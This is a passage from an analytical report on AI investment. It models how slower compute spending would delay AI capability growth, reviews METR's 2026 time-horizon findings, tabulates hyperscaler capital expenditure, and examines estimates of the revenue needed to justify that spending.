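To add such a backlog to the three-path example, suppose commitments collapse today but existing contracts keep purchases growing 2.5-fold a year for two more years, after which spending drops to half its starting level. Capacity after four years is then 8.6 times its starting level, twice as much as when spending halves immediately and slightly more than on the flat path. But the slowdown is much sharper when it comes, with capacity growth falling from 2.5-fold in the second year to 14% in the third. The collapse would not show up in installed capacity for two years. Buyers can cancel or postpone some orders, which would make the slowdown come sooner.

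### From slower compute to slower capability

The delays that Whitfill and colleagues find when compute slows come from a short economic model, in which the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by a factor A for the quality of algorithms:

**Y = F(A × C)**

Algorithms improve through research. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of ideas, with experimental compute E as the only input:

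**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ measures how much more compute speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If A is to grow at a steady rate, E^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute. Since both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, F has to be a power law over that period, meaning that a given percentage increase in effective compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage. With γ for the strength of that effect, the result is:

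**growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute**

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving one doubles the time between doublings. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Multiplying these gives 0.89, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. OpenAI's record is consistent with this, as its horizon and compute have grown at nearly the same rate.

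On these figures, if spending stopped rising, the time horizon would double about every two years once growth in compute had fallen to the 1.49-fold a year that better chips provide. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled every seven months.

Whitfill and colleagues could test one part of the model, the power law. They compared time horizon with training compute for the models in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open families whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on more or less data than was efficient. The line flattened somewhat among the largest models, which suggests diminishing returns.

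Whitfill and colleagues built a record of OpenAI's research spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converted the dollars into FLOP, and extended the record to 2030 with OpenAI's own spending projection, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, AI can complete a week-long task at 50% reliability about two years late, and a month-long task about four years late. Delays grow with the length of the task and the reliability required, because more of the progress toward harder milestones has to happen after the slowdown begins. When they allowed for the diminishing returns that there were hints of in their data, the delay for the week-long task rose from two years to seven.

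Another version of the calculation assumes that progress depends on researchers as well as chips. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while growth in compute halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation counts only human researchers.

### The test of 2026

AI progress in 2026 has cast doubt on the paper's assumption that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

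A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. If the horizon grows no faster than compute, compute must have grown at least tenfold a year, but it grew much more slowly. Epoch AI expects fourfold growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic's fourfold rise in spending, combined with better chips, implies sixfold growth. Growth of four- to sixfold would have doubled the horizon every five to seven months, so compute can explain much of the recent pace but not the acceleration.

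AI systems doing research are the leading candidate for the rest. METR used internal company data to study their contribution in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

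Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, rejects the strongest versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck. AI had accelerated growth in research labour, but growth in compute had not accelerated. If a shortage of compute strictly limited progress, the extra labour would have made little difference, yet progress roughly doubled in speed. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and notes that some algorithms may only emerge, or only become useful, in larger training runs. He also attributes part of the speed-up to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), which made progress easier for a while.

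The exact proportionality that Whitfill and colleagues derived no longer fits, and their forecast dates are outdated. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the current pace, AI models would reach it in under ten months, well before 2029, the date on the paper's original trend line. If the doubling time instead lengthened to two years, as the paper's model predicts for level spending, the same increase would take a little over five years.

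Which of these is closer to what would happen in a real spending freeze depends on how far AI labour can replace chips. AI researchers themselves run on chips, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to choose between running more of them and giving them more compute for experiments. The events of 2026 don't settle how well that would work, because labour and compute were both growing quickly. They show that progress can speed up without compute growing faster, but not that it can continue once compute stops growing.

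The measurements also have weaknesses. METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve that relates an AI agent's chance of success to the time people needed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, and agents do worse on messier work. Estimates also become noisier as models succeed at more of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November figure of 27 hours comes from newer, harder tasks. Cotra had calculated that the 2019 to 2025 pace would lead to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The level models have reached is therefore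 less striking than their growth rate, although the change of tasks makes this comparison imprecise.

For a test of proportionality, the growth rate of time horizons matters more than their level, and it also seems more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

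However, the same proportional increase in time horizon is not equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens the assumption that one power law covers the whole period from 2019, but it does not explain the speed-up of 2026, because the leading models had already passed the 2-to-30-minute range.

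A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark trend holds for work outside the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the internal figures are the better guide to research work, AI labour may make up for missing chips less than the benchmark trend suggests.

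### What a slowdown would leave in place

If investment fell, companies would keep the models they have already trained. A model is a set of stored numbers that anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep running, so an assessment of what AI can already do would not change.

The chips would remain too, and developers are getting more out of them. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the remaining 1.8-fold gain presumably came from newer chips that suit the work better, and that part would fade without new purchases. Software improvements would carry over to the chips already installed.

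Some algorithmic progress would also continue. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently been equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 3.5 each year, with an interval of roughly 2 to 37. In their model, this progress slows when experimental compute grows more slowly. With level spending, it would settle at about 1.5 times a year, which together with better chips would still double effective training compute about every 11 months. Algorithmic progress would slow less if AI systems can find better algorithms without additional chips for experiments.

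## How much is being spent, and how much compute does it buy?

Spending has not levelled off yet. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected capital expenditure figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to calibrate a model of economic growth. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, the paper gave a forecast of $755 billion for that year and an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. Four of the five companies have since updated their plans.

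| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as of June | 2026, as of October | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 795 | 1,090 |
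| Kind of figure | observed | observed | observed | observed | mostly guidance | mostly guidance | analysts' estimate |

Guidance is what a company tells investors it expects to spend. Two of the 2026 figures are partly estimates. Microsoft gives guidance only on calls with investors, so Wachter and Wachter extrapolated its June figure from quarterly results. They also converted Oracle's guidance from its fiscal year to the calendar year, and the October column repeats that number.

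*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) is the source of the October guidance and also adds up the quarterly results of the four largest spenders. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier: $78.7 billion at Amazon, $51.4 billion at Alphabet, $45.2 billion at Microsoft and $34.9 billion at Meta. By the end of September their total for the year had passed $515 billion. Their guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion therefore leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. Amazon's share of that would be under $50 billion, so it will either cut its spending sharply or exceed its guidance.

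Spending guidance has mostly risen during the year. In January, the four companies planned to spend a total of about $640 billion in 2026. Microsoft made the small cut in October, lowering its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A company can therefore spend less than planned without wanting less compute.

No company has published a spending figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Wachter and Wachter based their estimates on signed customer contracts, leases that have not yet begun and recent growth. One of these indicators, Alphabet's purchase commitments, has since risen from $332 billion in March to $924 billion in September, though the commitments run over several years and do not all pay for chips.

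### Why published totals differ

The largest published totals cover more companies. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts spending of $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce counts nine companies, adding ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the five in the table. It recently raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%.

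Both counts leave out xAI, which owns its data centres, and the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Wachter and Wachter put the spending of xAI and four neoclouds at $17 billion in 2024, about $40 billion in 2025 and $95 billion in 2026. This comes on top of the five-company total, because when Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud such as CoreWeave, it records the rent as an operating cost, and only CoreWeave records capital expenditure. Oracle's figure also understates the compute in its data centres, because some customers pay for the chips in advance or bring their own. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the true build-out there could be 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle reports at the peak.

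Fiscal years distort the growth rate more than the totals. Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May, and the table uses those years up to 2025 but the calendar year for 2026. For both companies, the 2026 figure therefore covers a period ending about 18 months after the 2025 figure's. On a calendar basis, the quarterly results reported by Wachter and Wachter show that Microsoft spent about $83 billion in 2025 instead of $65 billion, and Oracle about $34 billion instead of $21 billion. This correction raises the five-company total for 2025 to roughly $412 billion and lowers the growth rate for 2026 from 109% to 93%.

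Counting leases consistently lowers the growth rate further. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on such leases in its capital expenditure. Amazon does not, so its third-quarter figure is $75.9 billion in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) but $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's count, which adds the leases. The difference is much larger at Microsoft, which paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment in the quarter to September 2025 but had a total of about $35 billion with finance leases. The table uses the cash measure up to 2025 and the total with leases for the October guidance, which exaggerates the increase.

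Fitzgerald's 84% is the better measure of growth because it compares the same quarter in both years and counts leases in each. Amazon's (2026) accounts imply net purchases of about $211 billion in the 12 months to September, up a similar 82% from $116 billion.

Some of the money has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The 2022 total of $155 billion was largely ordinary spending on cloud computing, warehouses and offices. If ordinary spending had stayed at $155 billion a year, the rest would have grown about 2.5-fold in 2026, on the calendar basis. That estimate is probably too high, because ordinary spending has also grown and the 2022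 total already included some AI spending. Spending on AI has probably grown between 1.8-fold and 2.5-fold in a year.

### From dollars to compute

How much compute a budget buys depends on how much of it goes to chips and on what those chips cost:

**growth in compute bought = growth in spending × change in the share spent on chips × growth in compute per dollar of chips**

The share of capital expenditure that goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors, can change a lot in a year. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's results, the company's capital expenditure rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, and about 75% of it went to these assets, up from 50% a year earlier. Spending on them therefore nearly doubled (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95), while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell by about a third. Microsoft can keep this up only while it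 has finished buildings to fill or can rent them from others. In the same quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Its servers last about six years and its data centres up to 40, so some of the buildings it spent money on in 2026 will house chips it has not yet bought.

Higher prices raise spending without adding anything physical. If a company doubles its budget while the price of everything in a data centre rises by a quarter, it gets only 60% more equipment and floor space (2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6). Memory is the clearest example in 2026. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company's spending on short-lived assets included higher memory and storage costs. When Meta raised its spending guidance by $10 billion in April, it cited higher component prices and, to a lesser extent,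 the cost of data centres for later years, neither of which adds compute in 2026. Construction costs also vary. Wachter and Wachter use $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt for a data-centre campus, so $30 billion could pay for two to three gigawatts.

Better chips, by contrast, increase the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for price-performance already reflects any rise in chip prices, but it leaves out buildings and the memory and storage that companies buy separately. In the example above, doubling the budget buys 60% more equipment. If the chips were also 49% better for the money, that would give about 2.4 times as much compute.

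How much compute a dollar buys also depends on the seller's profit margin. Google's own TPUs cost it much less per unit of computing than the average AI chip, so a shift from Nvidia's chips to a company's own designs can raise capacity faster than spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose only 14% between the same two quarters.

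However, not all of those chips belong in Alphabet's capital expenditure. Alphabet has begun selling complete TPU systems to customers, and it records goods held for sale as inventory. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but unsold TPU systems could explain it.

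### Comparing the growth rates

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The four largest US companies had raised their spending by 84%. Multiplying that 1.84-fold increase by the 1.49-fold gain in price-performance gives 2.7. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate partly by luck, because the two series measure different things.

Epoch AI estimates the total stock of chips in place worldwide, while capital expenditure is the money a few companies spend in a given period. The stock includes chips that neoclouds, Chinese companies and Oracle's customers paid for. It also lags spending, so capacity in 2026 reflects the smaller budgets of earlier years, along with purchases of chips for existing buildings.

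The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is a closer match for spending, and it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that by the 1.84-fold growth in capital expenditure suggests that a dollar of capital expenditure bought about 36% more compute than a year earlier. Epoch AI's central estimate for a dollar spent on chips alone is 49%. More expensive memory and more construction would explain the gap, but 36% is also the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for chips, so the gap may not be real. If AI spending did grow 2.5-fold, though, a dollar bought no more compute than the year before, and rising costs and advance payments absorbed the entire gain from better chips.

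Forecasters expect record spending in 2027 but slower growth. Wachter and Wachter's estimate is 44% above their forecast for 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a trillion dollars, 37% more than their current guidance, and TrendForce expects 60% growth for its nine companies. If price-performance keeps improving at 49% a year and the share of spending that goes to chips holds steady, purchases of compute would grow between 2-fold and 2.4-fold, a little slower than the recent 2.5-fold.

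### The sums against the US economy

Wachter and Wachter also compare the spending with the size of the US economy.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The October guidance would raise the 2026 shares to about 2.5% and 14.5%. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, so the AI build-out passed that level in 2026. The AI shares somewhat overstate activity in the United States because the companies report worldwide spending.

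The spending raises US GDP by less than the amount spent, because GDP counts only what the country produces. When an American company buys a chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports rise by the same amount, and GDP does not change because imports are subtracted. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate from the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in real GDP in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 percentage points.

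For projections of compute, it is more useful to compare future spending with the whole economy. If spending grows from $795 billion by 1.7-fold a year, the rate implied by chip sales since 2024, and US GDP grows 3% a year in current dollars, the five companies would be spending about $6.6 trillion a year by 2030, or 19% of US GDP. All private fixed investment in the United States, including houses, factories and offices, is now about 17% of GDP. If spending instead tripled every year from 2027, as fivefold growth in training compute would eventually require, the five companies would be spending more than US GDP by 2030.

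## How much revenue would the spending need?

Spending on AI computing pays off only if customers eventually buy enough AI products to cover it. Required revenue is the sales to end customers needed to cover a given amount of capital expenditure, under stated assumptions about margins and asset lives. The best-known estimate is by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, who first published it in September 2023 and has updated it every year since. It became known as the "$600 billion question" after the 2024 version.

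### Cahn's calculation

Cahn starts with Nvidia's run-rate revenue from data centres, meaning one quarter's sales multiplied by four. This is roughly what Nvidia's customers pay for AI chips in a year. He doubles it to cover the rest of the data centre, including buildings, energy and backup generators. He then doubles it again because he assumes that companies selling AI need a gross margin of 50%, which means their sales have to be twice their computing costs.

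**required revenue = Nvidia's run-rate data-centre revenue × 2 × 2**

In *AI's $200B Question*, Cahn applied this calculation to a run rate of $50 billion. When Sequoia published *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024, the forecast run rate had tripled to $150 billion. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) gives the whole series. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026.

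| $ billions | Nvidia's run rate | Cost of the data centres | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| November 2026 (reworked) | 430 | 861 | 1,722 |

The run rates for 2025 and July 2026 are Cahn's totals divided by four. He uses Nvidia's forecast for the last quarter of its financial year, and doing the same here would make the latest figure slightly higher. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion that quarter, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that it includes an extra week. If data centres again bring in 93% of sales, the latest figure would be about $1.8 trillion after correcting for the extra week, or $1.9 trillion without the correction.

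Both multipliers are rough. In 2023, Cahn described the first doubling as the cost of energy alone. When readers challenged the ratio, he pointed out that Nvidia had used the same one in a presentation to analysts. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) puts chips at 60% to 70% of a data centre's capital cost, which would make the multiplier about 1.5 instead of 2. But Nvidia's sales leave out Google's TPUs and other rival chips, and Cahn expects his method to underestimate by more as these chips spread and memory becomes more expensive. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis, assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of spending on AI computing hardware. Adding the other 25% and setting chips at 65% of the total cost gives $1.77 trillion, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

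Cahn also changed what the 50% margin covers. In 2023, it was for the company using the chips, and he noted that cloud providers would need their own margin on top. In 2026, he described it as covering both the cloud provider and the AI company. If each needed a 50% gross margin, the cloud provider would charge twice its costs, and the AI company would charge twice what it paid the cloud provider. Required revenue would then be four times the cost of the data centres, or $3.4 trillion.

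### A lifetime total, often reported as a yearly one

Cahn's total is the revenue that one year's capital expenditure has to bring in over the equipment's working life. He said so in 2023 and again in 2026, but press reports often presented it as a yearly requirement. The titles of Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* and TechSpot's *Big Tech needs to generate $600 billion in annual revenue* both contain this error, although the TechSpot article correctly describes lifetime revenue. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* also repeats the annual version. In July 2026, StrictlyVC (2026) mistakenly presented the $1.5 trillion as infrastructure spending for 2026, which is twice Cahn's estimate of that spending.

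Cahn's own comparisons made the confusion more likely. The 2024 post doesn't use the word "lifetime", and it subtracts one year of AI revenue from the $600 billion to get a "$500B hole". Cahn's deliberately generous guesses put that revenue at roughly $100 billion a year. If the chips last five years, though, the $600 billion comes to $120 billion a year, and the chips in the 2023 calculation add another $40 billion a year. With the same revenue guesses, the yearly shortfall would have been about $60 billion.

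Cahn also gives the sum of his four totals, about $3 trillion, as the lifetime revenue needed to pay for everything bought since ChatGPT's launch. He says a precise version would use actual sales over each 12 months instead of run rates, which overstate a year's purchases when sales are rising.

The yearly requirement is each year's total divided by the life of the chips, added up over the years whose chips are still working. The table shows this sum, using the reworked figure for 2026 and counting that year's purchases as if they were already earning revenue.

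| $ billions a year | For 2026 purchases alone | For all purchases since 2023 still in use | If purchases stay at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year life | 574 | 1,054 | 1,722 |
| Five-year life | 344 | 672 | 1,722 |
| Six-year life | 287 | 560 | 1,722 |

The last column is the same for every chip life. Once spending has stayed level for as long as the chips last, a company with five-year chips has five equal years of purchases in service, and each must earn a fifth of its lifetime requirement every year. Together they must earn the lifetime requirement for one year's purchases. The press version would therefore be right for an industry whose spending had levelled off. It was wrong about 2024 because spending was still growing, so most of the older purchases were much smaller and the yearly requirement was lower.

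### How long does a chip keep earning?

Nobody yet knows how long the current chips will earn money. Companies usually spread the cost of AI chips over four to six years in their accounts, as a yearly charge called depreciation. They spread the cost of buildings over about 20 years, and the cost of power equipment often over 25 or more. Lee and Greenbaum call the chips' useful life the most influential variable in the total cost of the AI build-out, because a short life means buying replacements sooner.

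The argument that chips have a short useful life rests on how quickly new chips improve. In 2024, Cahn noted that Nvidia's upcoming B100 would offer 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more, so each dollar would buy twice as much performance. He thought investors were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years. Patel and Dean go further and treat chips as worthless after three years because newer designs make them obsolete.

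Lee and Greenbaum report that rental prices for Nvidia's older A100s and H100s imply a longer useful life, of five to six years or more. An outdated chip can still run smaller models or generate training data, and its owner will keep it running as long as the rent covers power and upkeep. But Lee and Greenbaum caution that the high rents may reflect the current shortage of computing. If so, they are a poor guide to what chips bought in 2026 will earn in 2030, when there may be far more competing capacity.

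Epoch AI estimates that chip price-performance improves by 49% a year. If rents fall at the matching rate, about a third a year, a chip that runs for five years earns 38% of its lifetime revenue in the first year and 81% in the first three. Whether an accountant depreciates the chip over three or five years then matters less than whether customers are ready to pay as soon as it is installed. In a lasting shortage, earnings would be spread more evenly and the fourth and fifth years would matter more.

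The accounting schedule affects when a cost reduces profits, but doesn't change the cash a company has spent. In Lee and Greenbaum's example, a $50,000 chip with a five-year schedule adds $10,000 a year to its owner's expenses, even if it becomes uneconomic to run sooner. Much of the current spending has yet to reduce profits. According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), capital expenditure relative to depreciation has exceeded its peaks in earlier investment cycles, including the dot-com boom. Rising depreciation will therefore reduce companies' reported profits for years, even if their spending stops growing.

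Chip life affects projected compute less than it affects the revenue needed. In the earlier example where spending stays flat, capacity grows 7.9-fold over four years if chips last five years, and 6.7-fold if they last three. Shortening chip life from five years to three raises the yearly revenue needed for one year's purchases by two thirds.

### Margin, asset life and required return

Cahn's calculation spreads the cost evenly and leaves out interest. Investors also want a return on the money while they wait. For a data-centre cost K, an asset life of L years, a required return r and a margin m, the revenue needed each year is:

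**yearly revenue = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L) ÷ (1 − m)**

Apart from the final division, this is the formula for the fixed yearly payment on a loan of K at interest rate r. With no required return, the payment is K ÷ L. The table applies the formula to the $861 billion cost of 2026 purchases.

| $ billions a year | Three years | Five years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% margin, no return | 410 | 246 | 205 |
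| 30% margin, 10% return | 494 | 324 | 282 |
| 50% margin, no return | 574 | 344 | 287 |
| 50% margin, 10% return | 692 | 454 | 395 |

The highest revenue requirement is 3.4 times the lowest. Asset life has the largest effect, since halving it from six years to three roughly doubles the required revenue in the rows without a return. Raising the margin from 30% to 50% adds 40%. A 10% return adds 21% over three years and 38% over six, because investors wait longer for their money. The last row probably counts some profit twice, since the 50% margin must cover research and staff but may also leave something for investors.

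All of these figures are calculated as if buildings lasted only as long as chips. If half of the $861 billion paid for assets that lasted 20 years, the revenue required with a 50% margin, five-year chips and no return would fall from $344 billion a year to $215 billion. That is probably too low, because part of that half pays for networking equipment and memory, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings.

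### Rival estimates

Other analysts have published estimates between $400 billion and $2 trillion, but they cover different periods and amounts of investment.

| | Investment | Required revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Dean, 2025 | $400 billion in one year | $400 billion | life of the data centres |
| Cahn, July 2026 | about $750 billion in one year | $1.5 trillion | life of the data centres |
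| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion | every year |
| J.P. Morgan, 2025 | modelled AI investment through 2030 | $650 billion | every year, without end |

Patel and Dean set the lowest revenue requirement, which is that the data centres under construction bring in as much over their lifetime as they cost to build. This leaves nothing for electricity, staff or profit. If chips last three years, as they assume, recovering one year's spending would take about $133 billion of revenue a year. They think AI companies could earn more than $400 billion a year by the end of the decade. For example, if each of the world's 27 million software engineers had a $1,000-a-month AI agent, this would bring in $324 billion a year.

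Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) gives the highest estimate, $2 trillion of revenue a year. Bain estimated that meeting demand for AI computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of investment a year, and that cloud companies would need four dollars of revenue for every dollar invested to sustain that spending. Even if companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, Bain estimated that revenue would fall $800 billion a year short. The title of Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) is misleading, since part of the $2 trillion would be existing IT spending moved to the cloud.

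These three estimates can be compared if spending stays level at $500 billion a year, because the revenue needed over the lifetime of one year's investment then equals the revenue needed each year. Patel and Dean's test would require $500 billion of revenue a year, Cahn's $1 trillion and Bain's $2 trillion. The estimates differ only in the share of revenue assumed to go to things other than building data centres. Bain's ratio comes from established cloud businesses, which may need more revenue per dollar of investment than a company selling AI models.

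According to Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* (2025), the bank calculated that a 10% return on its modelled AI investments through 2030 would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity", or $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. J.P. Morgan Asset Management later described the same sum as a return on "current AI investments", which makes the target sound more immediate than it is.

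Assuming that the revenue continues "into perpetuity" makes the $650 billion estimate much lower. Earning a 10% return on an asset that lasts forever requires 10% of its price each year, but if the asset lasts five years, it requires 26%, because the owner also has to recover the price. Fortune (2026) reported in June that J.P. Morgan had raised its estimate of global AI capital expenditure through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. If the $650 billion is based on about $5.1 trillion of investment, the return alone would require $510 billion a year, leaving $140 billion for electricity, staff and replacement chips. Replacing half of the $5.1 trillion every five years would cost about $510 billion a year, so $650 billion looks too low unless the investment behind it was much smaller.

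Goldman Sachs's June 2024 report *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024) collects interviews and essays about whether roughly $1 trillion of planned AI spending would pay off. People often cite it alongside Cahn's required-revenue calculation, but it contains no such calculation of its own. In it, Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked what "$1tn problem" AI would solve. He argued that earlier technologies such as online shopping had been cheaper from the start than what they replaced, whereas AI was expensive. His team had found that AI could update data in its company models faster than people, but at six times the cost.

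The economists in the report disagreed about the total benefit. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected AI to add about 0.9% to US GDP over ten years, and Goldman's Joseph Briggs expected 6.1%. At today's GDP, these gains would be worth roughly $290 billion and $1.9 trillion a year. By Cahn's method, all purchases since 2023 would require $672 billion in revenue a year if they last five years. AI companies sell worldwide, but they receive only part of the value they create. The spending would be very hard to justify on Acemoglu's estimate, but on Briggs's it could pay off if sellers kept a reasonable share. Both forecasts predate the coding agents that, in Cahn's view, have since given AI a clearer way to earn money. But *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Covello was still asking in June 2026 when the profits would arrive.

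### What the calculations leave out

Sales of AI products don't have to cover the cost of all the equipment, because hyperscalers also use it to choose advertisements, rank search results and run ordinary cloud services. If ordinary work takes $155 billion a year, as assumed earlier, the five largest spenders' AI spending for 2026 is about $640 billion instead of $795 billion. Doubling it for margin gives required revenue of $1.28 trillion instead of $1.59 trillion. This correction applies mainly to estimates that start from capital expenditure, because Nvidia's data-centre sales already exclude warehouses and most ordinary servers. Those sales do include chips that improve advertising. Companies still have to recover the cost of these chips, but the money appears as advertising revenue, where outsiders can't easily separate it from what the company would have earned anyway.

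AI can also pay for itself by lowering costs. A hyperscaler that uses its own chips for work it once paid people to do gets a return that doesn't appear in AI revenue. Customers' savings, by contrast, help repay the chips only if customers pay some of that money to the AI company. Briggs expects large savings to drive adoption. Covello replies that rivals can use the same tools, so competition will turn the savings into lower prices instead of higher profits. Even then, companies might have to keep paying for AI to stay competitive, which would still give the seller revenue.

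Competition among sellers is a greater danger to the investment. In his 2024 post, Cahn compared GPU rental to air travel, where high fixed costs and many competitors push prices down towards the cost of serving one more customer. He contrasted it with railways, whose owners could charge more because few tracks connected the same two places. Cheap computing would be good for customers and for the start-ups that Cahn invests in, but the companies that bought the chips could lose money. AI could therefore bring large economic benefits without producing the revenue that further spending on compute requires.

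Revenue can also look too low because spending comes first. Patel and Dean note that OpenAI and Anthropic were using about $100 billion of capital expenditure a year in 2025, mostly through their cloud providers, against $20 billion of revenue. They consider this reasonable for companies whose revenue had been tripling every year. Kash Rangan, a software analyst at Goldman Sachs, similarly argues in the 2024 report that in every computing cycle infrastructure comes first, then platforms, then applications.

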